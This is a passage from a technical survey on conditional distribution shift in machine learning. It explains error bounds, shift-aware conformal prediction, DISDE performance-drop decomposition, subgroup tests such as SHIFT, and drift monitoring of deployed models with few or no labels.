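Chen and Xia estimate both terms from labelled samples. The usual estimate of the input cost is much too high when there are many features, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. They therefore split each sample in half, measure the distance between the halves, and use it to correct the distance between the domains. Their convergence theorem for this correction assumes that the matching penalty β is zero, so it does not apply to their experiments, which use β = 0.2. Their theorem for the paired shift does apply, because it assumes that β is positive.

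### How close the bound came in experiments

The enzyme contest provided 9,000 mutated enzymes from 180 families, with 20 input features per enzyme. Chen and Xia trained a small neural network on 60 families and computed an error bound for each of the other 120. Most of the errors were slightly below the bound, and families with higher bounds generally had higher errors. The 60 source families were those with the smallest error in a preliminary fit, so the target families were harder to predict. That may have increased both the target errors and the estimated shift.

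For images, Chen and Xia used the features from the network's last hidden layer as x, so f was only the final linear classifier, whose steepness is easy to calculate. They compared ordinary training with two methods that match the features across domains, MMD and CORAL (which matches covariances), and computed the bound repeatedly during training. On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the target error closely. Both matching methods had a smaller bound and a smaller error than ordinary training, so the danger Zhao and colleagues describe did not arise there.

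PACS has 9,991 images of objects in different styles, and its features have 2,048 dimensions instead of 128. On PACS, the bound was much higher than the error, although the two still rose and fell together within each run. It may help compare stages of training, but it is too loose to guarantee a level of accuracy.

Chen and Xia used synthetic data to compare this bound with that of Zhao and colleagues, which needs the true labelling functions and so is hard to compute on real data. The labels followed a logistic curve in ten Gaussian inputs. Chen and Xia moved the target's inputs, rotated the direction in which the curve rises, or changed the curve's intercept. Their bound became the tighter of the two as each kind of shift grew. This setting favours their bound because the true curve never rises by more than 0.25 per unit of distance, so a model that fits it well has a small L_f. When only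 the inputs moved, both bounds rose although the actual error hardly changed.

All these estimates used target labels, from which the error could have been computed directly. They show how closely the bound follows the error, but they do not offer a way to predict a model's error in a domain without labels.

### Prediction sets that allow for conditional shift

When target labels are unavailable, one can assume a limit on the conditional shift and prepare for the worst case within that limit. In *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, Ai and Ren do this for conformal prediction, which outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%.

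The standard method sets aside some labelled source records and gives each a score, such as the distance between its label and the model's prediction. The prediction set for a new case contains every label whose score is at or below the 90th percentile of these scores. The guarantee that this set contains the true label 90% of the time holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the source records.

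Ai and Ren change two steps. They weight the scores by an estimate of the density ratio q(x)/p(x) to correct for the change in the input marginal. They also raise the percentile to allow for the worst change in the conditional, assuming that the KL divergence between the two conditionals is at most ρ at every input.

The new percentile follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a prediction set contains the true label with probability s under the source's p(y|x). The lowest probability t that a target within the limit can give it satisfies

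t ln(t/s) + (1 − t) ln((1 − t)/(1 − s)) = ρ, with t below s

For ρ = 0.01, setting t = 0.9 gives s = 0.937. Using the 93.7th percentile of the weighted scores therefore keeps coverage at 90% or more, apart from a loss from errors in the estimated density ratio. A second version of the method also models the distribution of the scores at each input. The loss then depends on the product of the errors in the density ratio and the score model, so it is small if either estimate is accurate.

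The assumption about ρ is stronger than necessary. The worst-case coverage t is jointly convex in s and ρ, so the same guarantee holds if the average KL divergence over the target's inputs is at most ρ. This average is the conditional term in the chain rule. For Target C, using it would reduce the required ρ from 0.511 to 0.051.

An earlier method by Cauchois and colleagues allows for the worst case over joint distributions. To cover the same target, its radius must also include the input part of the KL divergence. In the joint worst case, all the divergence within that radius can then come from changes in the labels, even though the unlabelled target records show that part of the shift was in the inputs.

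Ai and Ren compared the two methods on simulated data with 50 Gaussian inputs. They moved the means of two inputs by η, which makes the input part η². The conditional part was 0.01. The table shows the percentile each method needs for 90% coverage, calculated from these exact values.

| η | Input part | Joint radius | Percentile, joint | Percentile, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 94.9 | 93.7 |
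| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 99.7 | 93.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 99.99 | 93.7 |

With 1,000 calibration records, the 99.99th percentile lies beyond the largest score, so the method has to include every possible label. The joint method often produced infinitely long intervals. Standard conformal prediction and a version that corrected only for shift in the inputs covered fewer than 90% of cases, while Ai and Ren's methods came close to 90% at ρ = 0.01.

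The simulated conditional shift was the worst case for that radius. It made errors larger than 1.86, the 93.7th percentile of an accurate model's errors, more common and smaller errors less common. A different shift with the same KL divergence would usually leave the coverage above 90%.

The pattern was the same when Ai and Ren trained on incomes in New York and predicted incomes in South Dakota, aiming for 80% coverage. Correcting for the shift in the inputs improved coverage but left it below 80%. The joint method covered far more than 80%. Because there were only two income classes, its prediction sets must often have included both, and a set with both tells the user nothing. Allowing for a limited conditional shift gave coverage near 80% for a wide range of ρ. The methods ranked the same way in a study of whether people would share headlines about COVID-19, where the original participants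 were the source and the participants in a replication were the target.

The Wasserstein bound of Xu and colleagues, discussed earlier, also stays above zero when nothing has shifted. At each x, the loss of coverage is at most √(2κL W₁), where W₁ is the distance between the two conditionals, L limits the density of the scores, and κ limits how fast a score changes with the label. To average this over the target's inputs, they replace √W₁ with the larger quantity W₁ + ¼. With κ = L = 1, the bound is then at least 35 percentage points, even with no shift. They could instead have bounded the average of √W₁ by the square root of the average W₁, which is zero when nothing has shifted.

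Someone still has to choose ρ, and unlabelled records may not be enough to determine it, as in Target B. Ai and Ren suggest using knowledge of the application, or estimating an upper limit from a small labelled target sample. If neither is possible, they suggest computing the prediction sets for a series of values and letting the user weigh protection against width. Another option is to infer a plausible value of ρ from the size of the observed input shift, which assumes that the two are related.

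Assuming too small a radius weakens the guarantee but does not remove it. If the user assumes ρ = 0.01 and the true value is 0.04, the coverage of a nominal 90% set can fall to about 86%.

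## How much of a performance drop comes from p(y|x)

Bounds and prediction sets account for the worst conditional shift within some limit. An analyst with labelled target records can instead measure how far a model's performance has fallen and how much of the drop comes from p(y|x). That amount depends on the model, the loss, and the inputs at which the analyst compares the source and target versions of p(y|x).

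### A large shift can have a small effect

A conditional divergence is never negative, and any change in p(y|x) at an input with positive weight adds to it. The effect of that change on a model's loss at x is R_Q(x) − R_P(x), which can be positive, negative or zero. In Target D, for example, the average total variation between the conditionals, C, is 0.144, but the total effect on the error rate is zero because the extra mistakes among non-graduates cancel the reduction among graduates.

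With two labels and the error rate as the loss, the shift in p(y|x) changes the error rate at each x by an amount equal to the total variation there. The error rate falls if the labels have moved towards the model's prediction and rises if they have moved away. C is the average size of these changes, regardless of sign, so the total effect can lie anywhere between −C and C.

Input shifts also vary in how much they affect performance. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* that a variable can shift a lot without affecting performance, because the model may give it little weight. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) compares a tumour classifier's home site with two other sites. Images from both sites differ greatly from the home site's, but performance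 drops substantially at only one.

### Three ways to split the drop

Adding and subtracting the reweighted source risk splits the rise in risk into an input term and a conditional term:

target risk − source risk = [ Σ q(x) R_P(x) − Σ p(x) R_P(x) ] + Σ q(x) [ R_Q(x) − R_P(x) ]

The input term is the performance change from switching to the target's mix of people while keeping the source's conditional risk. The conditional term is the further change from switching to the target's p(y|x) for those people. Feng and colleagues compare this kind of split to the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, which economists have used since 1973 to divide an income gap between two groups into a part due to differences in their characteristics and a part due to differences in how those characteristics are rewarded.

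One can also change p(y|x) first, while the inputs are still those of the source, and change the inputs afterwards. The conditional term then has source weights. Cai and colleagues choose a third route, called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), which makes the change in p(y|x) at the shared distribution s(x). This gives three terms:

Σ s(x) R_P(x) − Σ p(x) R_P(x), for the inputs, from source to shared

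\+ Σ s(x) [ R_Q(x) − R_P(x) ], for p(y|x)

\+ Σ q(x) R_Q(x) − Σ s(x) R_Q(x), for the inputs, from shared to target

The next table shows all three splits for Target C and for the first example, in which the share of graduates rose from 50% to 80% and their chance of a higher income fell from 0.7 to 0.5. It sums DISDE's two input terms and gives all values in percentage points of error.

| | Target C: p(y\|x) | Target C: inputs | First example: p(y\|x) | First example: inputs |
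|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two terms, target weights | 4 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| DISDE, shared weights | 8.2 | −4.2 | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| Two terms, source weights | 20 | −16 | 10 | 12 |

In Target C the error of the rule y = x rises from 10% to 14%, and each split adds up to those 4 points. With target weights, the conditional term compares the actual target with the same people under the source's p(y|x). Graduates are 10% of the target and the rule's error among them has risen by 40 points, so the term is 4 points. DISDE's conditional term is 8.2 points because graduates are 21% of the shared distribution. Moving from the shared distribution to the target then lowers the error by 4.2 points, because graduates are now the harder group to predict and their share falls from 21% to 10%.

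Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Using target weights measures how much error would disappear if p(y|x) returned to what it was in the source. This requires the source's conditional risk at every target input, including inputs that are rare in the source. DISDE requires that risk only where both domains have data, and its conditional term measures how much worse the model does on people who are reasonably common in both.

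The choice of weighting can change whether p(y|x) accounts for most of the drop. In the first example, its share is 73% with target weights, 62% with DISDE and 45% with source weights. A claim that most of a drop comes from p(y|x) is therefore incomplete without the weighting.

Some analysts estimate only how much of the drop comes from a change in p(x) and attribute the rest to p(y|x). In credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests whether a change in borrower composition or a covariate shift can explain a drop in performance, and attributes any remaining drop to model degradation consistent with concept drift. However, the remainder also includes any error in estimating the effect of p(x). If the estimated density ratio is wrong, a pure covariate shift can leave a gap that looks like conditional shift.

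### How DISDE estimates the terms

DISDE needs labelled records from both domains, none of them used to train the model. The target sample can be far smaller than the one needed to train a new model. The procedure has four steps.

1. Average the model's loss over the source records and over the target records. These averages estimate the two ends of the split.
2. Pool the inputs and train a classifier to predict which domain each came from. Let c(x) be its probability that x is from the target, and let π be the target's share of the pooled records.
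3. Give each source record a weight proportional to c(x)/[(1 − π)c(x) + π(1 − c(x))], and each target record a weight proportional to (1 − c(x))/[(1 − π)c(x) + π(1 − c(x))]. These are the shared-distribution weights described earlier, with a denominator that corrects for unequal sample sizes.
4. Average the losses again with these weights, which gives the source's and the target's conditional risk over the shared distribution. The differences between consecutive averages are the three terms.

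For Target C with equal samples, an ideal classifier gives c(x) = 0.17 for graduates and 0.64 for non-graduates. The weighted source error is 10% and the weighted target error is 18.2%, so the conditional term is 8.2 percentage points. The classifier affects only the two weighted averages. If the classifier is wrong, it changes how the drop is divided among the terms but not the total, so a correct total is not evidence that the attribution is right.

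To get confidence intervals, one can repeatedly draw half the records without replacement, recompute the terms and use their spread. Cai and colleagues prove that this works in large samples if the classifier is a kernel-smoothing estimator, its true probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, and some smoothness conditions hold. The classifier can converge more slowly than the final estimates, with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/4). The proof does not cover some of the other classifiers they used in their experiments, such as random forests. They recommend the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples with replacement, because it gave similar intervals in those experiments, but they have not proved that it is valid.

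DISDE applies only to performance measures that average a loss over records, so it does not directly cover the F1 score or the error in the worst-affected group.

### Employment and satellite images

Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on shifts whose cause they knew. In one test, they trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, left education out of the inputs, and used Maryland as the target. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so leaving it out creates a conditional shift. In two other tests, the target was the general population, but one training set contained only people aged 25 or under and the other contained too many of them.

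The satellite test used images of land and buildings, taken before 2013 for the source and from 2016 onwards for the target. Cai and colleagues compared DANN, a method that matches features across domains, with ordinary training. They applied DISDE to the network's features z instead of x. The table gives the drop in accuracy due to each term, in percentage points.

| Shift | Inputs, source to shared | Conditional | Inputs, shared to target |
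|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |
| Satellite images, ordinary training | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Satellite images, DANN | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |

In all three census tests, the largest term matched the known cause, and remedies aimed at that cause raised accuracy. Retraining on West Virginia data with education included raised accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%. When the source had no one over 25, new training records from all ages raised target accuracy from 66% to 73%. When older people were only under-represented, reweighting the existing records raised it from 69% to 80%.

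The 17.2 points in the second row would look the same if p(y|x) had also changed among people over 25. The source has no records of anyone that old, so DISDE can't compare p(y|x) for them and counts all of the extra loss as an input effect. A small conditional term therefore doesn't rule out a change in p(y|x) for inputs that occur in only one domain. Cai and colleagues knew that p(y|x) was the same only because they had drawn both samples from one population.

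In the satellite test, DANN reduced the two feature terms from a combined 7.4 points to 1.7. But the conditional term rose from zero to 5.3, and the model was no more accurate on the target. Both networks used the same images and labels, so the conditional shift came from the features that DANN had learned. Zhao and colleagues had used an example with a single input to show that this could happen, and the satellite test is a case with real data.

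### How common is conditional shift in tables?

Liu and colleagues published the WhyShift benchmark in 2023 to find out which kind of shift causes real performance drops. It uses census tables on income, moving house and public health insurance, and traffic tables on accidents and taxi rides. For each pair of domains, they tuned XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and applied DISDE to its drop in accuracy. Among 169 source-target pairs with a drop of more than 8 percentage points, p(y|x) accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs and more than 60% of it in 70.2%.

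These figures cover only severe failures because of the 8-point threshold. They also depend on DISDE's weights, which can move a pair from one side of the 50% line to the other, as in the first example. But a large majority of pairs were above 60%, so the weights would have to change many of them substantially to reverse the general finding. The finding applies to census and traffic data, and most of the comparisons are between places. In the one comparison over time that Liu and colleagues highlight, changes in the inputs caused most of the drop.

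The type of shift also affects how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained 22 kinds of model with 200 settings each, plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy, and fitted a straight line. R² is the fraction of the variation in target accuracy that the line explains.

| Task and shift | Drop, points | Share from p(y\|x) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
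| Taxi ride length, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.371 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.379 |
| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Public insurance, New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

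The line fits best in the two settings where inputs cause most of the drop. There, choosing the model with the best source accuracy is a reasonable way to get good target accuracy, but it is much less reliable from California to Puerto Rico. However, R² does not fall steadily as the conditional share rises, since the taxi data have the largest share and an R² above 0.5. The highest R² comes from an artificial shift. Liu and colleagues created it by resampling Californians by age because they found few natural shifts dominated by inputs.

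### Newer models, and data other than tables

WhyShift predates most tabular foundation models, which are networks pretrained on very large numbers of tables, often synthetic ones. They take a labelled table as context and predict labels for new rows without further training. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tested one of these models, TabPFN v2, on six WhyShift settings and three datasets from TableShift, another benchmark. It was less accurate than XGBoost under both kinds of shift, but the gap was smaller on the datasets with covariate shift.

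This comparison is weak evidence about conditional shift, because the two groups of datasets also have different prediction tasks. For the TableShift data, Cheng and colleagues measure "concept shift" as the distance between a network's internal activations in the two domains. This distance is calculated without target labels, so it would be zero for Target B, where only p(y|x) changed.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on three TableShift datasets. From source to target, AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by between 0.003 and 0.060. Models that did better in the source generally did better in the target. The study did not separate the drops caused by changes in the inputs from those caused by changes in p(y|x),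 so it is unclear whether this pattern would also hold where conditional shift dominates.

Pretraining on changing data has not solved the problem either. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tried a version of TabPFN pretrained on synthetic tables that drift over time. On their 14 datasets, every harmful shift remained harmful, and this version did measurably worse on three of them.

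A few target labels may help more. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote table rows as text and used a language model to turn them into numerical features, hoping that information from the model's training data would make up for missing variables. Across 7,650 source-target pairs, the new features alone improved performance inconsistently, but models trained on them adapted well with just 32 labelled target records.

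Companies use language models to simulate customers in surveys. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) adapts DISDE to the gap between simulated and real answers, with the simulated panel as the source and the real customers as the target. Reweighting can correct a panel that contains too many young city dwellers, but not one that overstates how keen they are to buy.

Tigre and Souto cite Bisbee and colleagues, who fitted the same regressions to real and simulated answers to US election surveys. The real and simulated coefficients differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those cases they had opposite signs. Simulated people can therefore answer differently from real people with the same recorded characteristics. The two kinds of error can also cancel in the average, so a panel can match the overall survey result and still be wrong about particular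 groups.

### Finding where p(y|x) changed

A conditional term gives the average effect of the change but does not identify the people it affects. Liu and colleagues search for them in four steps:

1. Weight the source and target records to the shared distribution, as in DISDE.
2. Fit one prediction model to the weighted source records and another to the weighted target records.
3. At each input, take the absolute difference between the two predictions.
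4. Fit a shallow decision tree to these differences, and report the branches where they are largest.

For the shift from California to Puerto Rico, the tree identified a region of college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education. Adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican records from that region to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 chosen at random. Liu and colleagues also suspected that language played a role, because jobs in these fields depend on communication and most Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. Adding English proficiency to the features reduced the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1.

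The search does not test whether the differences it finds are due to chance. Two models fitted to different samples disagree somewhere even when p(y|x) is the same in both domains, and the tree is fitted to find the regions where they disagree most. Liu and colleagues present the case study as a heuristic illustration. A difference in predictions also does not necessarily mean that the deployed model performs worse, because the labels may have moved towards its predictions.

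*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a framework that tests for harm directly. The user chooses a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance τ for the rise in loss. The null hypothesis is that the change in p(y|x) has not raised the average loss by more than τ in any subgroup of at least that size. In Target D, the average effect on the error rate is zero, but with a tolerance of 5 points SHIFT should identify non-graduates, whose error rate has risen by 40 points.

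SHIFT avoids the problem of chance by splitting the data. It estimates R_P(x) and R_Q(x) on one part and selects the inputs where the estimated rise exceeds τ. It then tests on the other part whether the group's average rise exceeds τ, correcting for bias in the estimated risks. The second part played no role in choosing the group, so the search cannot inflate the result. SHIFT also has a parallel test for subgroups harmed by covariate shift.

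Singh and colleagues simulated a conditional change that affected only extreme values of one of ten inputs, with 8,000 records per domain. SHIFT detected it in 56% of runs, compared with 26% for a kernel test of conditional independence and 6% for MMD. These rates come from only 25 simulated datasets, so they are rough.

If a test finds a harmed subgroup, SHIFT looks for the variables responsible. For p(y|x), it tests whether a simpler change would explain the extra loss. In this simpler change, the new probability of y = 1 depends only on the old probability and a few chosen variables. SHIFT flags those variables if the test does not reject this explanation. With little data the test rejects few explanations, so SHIFT may flag a variable only because there was too little evidence to rule it out.

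A model that predicts public health insurance was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana than in Nebraska. SHIFT found a subgroup, about half of the Louisiana records, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and flagged demographic variables as a possible explanation. Updating the model only for that subgroup and those variables gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for retraining it for everyone and 0.692 for the original model. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap. SHIFT's subgroup tests also detected accuracy drops in a classifier of toxic online comments, using 768 numerical features of the text.

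### When a variable is missing

Attribution methods take the recorded features as given, and a different set of features can reverse the result. In the earlier smoking example, a model that predicts no disease for anyone is wrong for 8% of patients in one region and 11% in the other, where more patients smoke. The whole 3-point rise comes from p(y|x) if the records omit smoking and from the inputs if they include it, even though the patients, the model and its mistakes are the same.

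This is also how Cai and colleagues created the West Virginia case. The 6.3 points attributed to p(y|x) arise because people with the same recorded features have different levels of education in the two states. They do not mean that employers in Maryland treat similar people differently.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a hidden variable influences both the inputs and the label, a change in its distribution can change p(x), p(y), p(x|y) and p(y|x) all at once, even though p(x, y) is stable for each value of the hidden variable. In the paper's simulation, y rises with x within every domain, but a regression on the pooled data predicts that y falls as x rises. Giving the model the average and spread of x in each domain recovered the right direction, and giving it a recorded proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions further.

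The attribution is still useful as a description of the available records. If the data don't include smoking or education, reweighting by the recorded features cannot remove the conditional term. But the term alone is not evidence that the underlying process has changed. Feng and colleagues list other possible causes, including differences in how each domain measures the inputs or defines the outcome.

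A hospital case shows why the cause of a detected shift needs checking. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts which patients will be readmitted after discharge. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both covariate and conditional shift, but the two hospitals' data systems had extracted this number differently. After Singh and colleagues corrected it, the test for subgroups harmed by covariate shift was no longer significant.

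DISDE can be used to test a suspected missing variable without retraining the model, because the split can use variables that the model doesn't. For example, an analyst who obtains patients' smoking status can add it to x when training the domain classifier. If the conditional term shrinks and the input terms grow, smoking explains part of the apparent change in p(y|x). The analyst should also check the overlap, since adding a variable can shrink the conditional term just by leaving fewer comparable patients across the two datasets.

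A variable that explains one shift may not explain another. Including English proficiency removed most of the drop between California and Puerto Rico, but when Liu and colleagues added it to models moved from California to South Dakota, accuracy did not improve significantly.

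## Monitoring a deployed model with few or no labels

To attribute a drop in performance to a change in p(y|x), an analyst needs labelled records from the target, and the labels often arrive late. For example, a lender finds out whether a borrower pays late only months after making the loan. Until then, it has only the inputs and the model's outputs.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

The inputs in Target B have the same distribution as in the source, and so do the model's predictions, confidence scores and internal features, because the model computes them from x. A monitor that uses only the inputs and these quantities therefore raises an alarm equally often in both domains. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it detects Target B 5% of the time, no matter how much data it collects, even though the error of the rule y = x has risen from 10% to 30%.

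*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed in two application domains that when only p(y|x) changed, every label-free metric stayed exactly the same in every time window.

The same problem affects any attempt to estimate a model's accuracy without target labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the source distribution, the target's inputs and an assumption about the shift determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine the target's p(y|x). To see why for binary labels, suppose two different versions of p(y|x) both fit the available data and the assumption. A classifier that predicts 1 wherever the first version gives y = 1 a higher probability than the second does, and 0 elsewhere, is more accurate under the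 first version, so its accuracy can't be determined without knowing which version is correct.

In the earlier example with 82% graduates, the share of people with a higher income was 76% under covariate shift and 90% under label shift. A model that predicts a higher income for everyone would have an error of 24% under covariate shift and 10% under label shift. Assuming either kind of shift lets us estimate the error, but we cannot tell from unlabelled data which assumption is right.

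Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell-shaped classes and state that the two assumptions imply different errors for every classifier. But if the classes are equally common in the source, a threshold halfway between them has the same error under both assumptions. The rule y = x is a similar exception, with an error of 10% either way. A user who doesn't know which assumption holds still cannot rely on having such a classifier.

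### What an input alarm means

An input monitor compares recent inputs with a reference sample and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. Treating an alarm as a sign of harm means assuming that the inputs have moved to a region where the model is less accurate. Since p(y|x) can change even when the inputs don't, we have to assume that it won't before we can treat the absence of an alarm as a sign of safety.

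Both assumptions fail in the running example. An input monitor should raise an alarm for Target A, even though the error has not risen there, and it cannot detect that the error has tripled on Target B.

Monitoring inputs is nevertheless much more common than monitoring p(y|x). *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitored changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, while monitoring features and predictions received substantial attention.

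Alarms about input shift sometimes coincide with a drop in accuracy. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks to classify aerial photographs and applied them to images from another collection. One network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Tests from two open-source monitoring libraries generally detected the shift more often with windows of 64 images than with windows of 16. These tests compared image features without labels, so their results would have been the same whatever the true labels were. The two collections also differed in several ways, and the study did not separate the causes of the drop.

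### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest label-free estimate of a model's accuracy is its average confidence in its predictions. This works if the model is calibrated in the target, but calibration in the source is not enough. In the running example, the source's best predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to each person's more likely income class, so the estimated error is 10% in every target. This is correct for Targets A and D, but the true error is 30% in Target B and 14% in Target C.

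Garg and colleagues propose average thresholded confidence, which has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error on labelled source records that it was not trained on.
2. Choose a confidence threshold so that the share of these records below it equals the error.
3. Report the share of target records below the threshold as the estimated target error.

For example, if the source error is 10%, the threshold is set so that 10% of the source records fall below it. If 20% of the target records fall below that threshold, the estimated target error is 20%.

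This method doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but it assumes that the share of low-confidence cases still matches the share of errors. That assumption can fail even when p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a calibrated model has a confidence of 0.54 on 10% of source records and 0.94 on the rest, so its error is 10%. If the low-confidence share doubles to 20% and p(y|x) is unchanged, the true error is 14%. Estimating the error from average confidence gives the correct 14%, while the threshold method gives 20%.

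Real networks are seldom calibrated in a new domain, however, so the threshold method has a practical advantage. Garg and colleagues found its estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across a range of image and text benchmarks. They also point out that it must fail on some shifts. Target B is one of these, because the confidence scores there are the same as in the source.

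*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a way to monitor a model continuously by using a second model to estimate which predictions are wrong. A calibration step sets the alarm threshold to limit false alarms even when those estimates are imperfect. The method performed well in experiments with covariate shift, label shift and changes over time. But it cannot detect a change in p(y|x) that leaves the input distribution unchanged, because the estimated errors would not change either.

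### Two monitoring studies from 2026

Even with some labels, a small conditional shift can be hard to detect. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies selective predictors, which answer only when a confidence score is high enough. One experiment used models that classify what a user wants from a short request. The target was for at least 90% of the answers given to be correct (90% precision). To create a conditional shift, Priye and colleagues turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors and left the inputs unchanged.

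The monitor labelled 5% of traffic and tested two signals at 40 checkpoints, with a correction for repeated testing. When the shift affected 2.5% of cases, the monitor detected it within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. The 2,000 probes could be labelled requests sampled from 40,000, or they could be all the requests, of which only about 100 were labelled. The second reading would make the low rate easier to explain, because a test with 2,000 labels would detect a rise in error from 5% to 7.5% about 94% of the time, even after a correction for 80 tests.

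For larger shifts, Priye and colleagues report results on repair rather than detection. At a severity of 5%, they used new labels to choose a stricter confidence threshold. This restored precision to 91.3%, but the system then answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, no threshold passed the test for 90% precision, so the system abstained from every request. Reweighting by the inputs could not help in either case because the inputs had not changed. Reweighting with the known label frequencies did help with a different shift, in which requests outside the system's scope became more common. It raised precision from 75.3% to 93.5%, although the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

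Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested monitors on 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. The table had no outcome column, so they created a synthetic label by applying a rule to the features. The first rule used the visual similarity of items and made 22% of rows positive. They then partly replaced it with a rule based on text similarity, which would have made 45% of rows positive on its own. The features stayed the same in every row.

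The tests compared the features and the constructed label together, so they needed a label for every row. A test that used only the features could not have detected the change. The share of positive labels also rose, so the change was not purely conditional, and a test could succeed by detecting only the change in label frequency and not the new relationship between features and labels.

The best test was a fast approximation to MMD. With the stronger shifts, it raised an alarm in 80.4% of the time segments that contained a shift and 3.2% of those that did not. These shifts changed 5.2% to 10.3% of labels over the whole stream, including the period before the shift, and about 26% once the new rule was in full effect. The test detected none of the weaker shifts, which changed 0.29% to 0.57% of labels over the whole stream and 1.4% at full effect.

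The weaker shifts went undetected because the alarm threshold was too high, not because there was too little data. Each segment had about 2.75 million rows, and the reference sample had 100,000. At full effect, the weaker shift would raise the share of positive labels by roughly 0.6 percentage points, or more than four standard errors, if nothing else varied. But real traffic varies, and one of the 29 pre-shift segments used to set the threshold had a value about 20 times the average, apparently because of daily traffic patterns. That segment raised the threshold to about 15 times the average, which the weaker shifts never reached.

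Another test compared each variable separately and raised an alarm in every segment, with or without a shift. Two identifier columns differed more between the reference sample and the later segments than the label did.

### Testing repeatedly as labels arrive

The two-sample tests described earlier limit the chance of a false alarm in a single comparison. If a team runs 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. A sequential test limits the chance of any false alarm, however long it runs.

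Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use such a test to find out whether a model's risk has risen by more than a chosen tolerance ε. They compute an upper confidence limit U for the source risk from held-out records. As target labels arrive, they update a lower confidence limit L for the target risk, constructed so that it remains valid at all times simultaneously. They raise an alarm when

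L > U + ε

If the error probabilities of the two limits add up to 5%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test makes no assumption about whether p(x) or p(y|x) has changed, but the loss must be bounded. Labels can arrive late or in batches, but they must be representative. For example, if a lender learns only whether approved applicants repay, the test measures risk only for approved applicants.

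The target distribution can also drift over time. The test then uses the average risk since monitoring began, which can delay an alarm. Suppose the source error is 10%, the tolerance is five points, and the target changes to Target B after 1,000 normal records. Even without sampling error, the average takes another 333 records to exceed 15%. If the change comes after 10,000 normal records, the average takes another 3,333.

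Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and raising an alarm when any of them rejects. This removes the dilution, but the guarantee then limits how often false alarms occur rather than the chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another detection scheme, whose expected delay is shorter when the rise in risk is larger.

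### Conformal martingales

Conformal martingales detect changes in a distribution rather than rises in risk. In *Testing for concept shift online*, Vovk (2020) ranks each new case against earlier cases with the same label, by how typical it is of that label. If p(x|y) has not changed, every rank is equally likely. The method starts with a capital of 1 and bets at fair odds against the hypothesis of no change. If there is no change, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so raising an alarm at 20 keeps the lifetime false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

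Vovk uses "concept shift" for a change in p(x|y), not p(y|x). In the running example, Vovk's test should therefore raise an alarm in Target A, where p(y|x) has not changed, but not in Target D, where it has. To test for a change in p(y|x) instead, one could swap the roles of x and y and rank labels among earlier cases with the same input, but this works only if the inputs take few values.

A second martingale tests for changes in the labels. If the two martingales are randomized independently, the product of their capitals is also a valid test for any change in the joint distribution. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the two logarithms, so the evidence for a shift splits into one part from each martingale, much as the chain rule splits the joint KL divergence.

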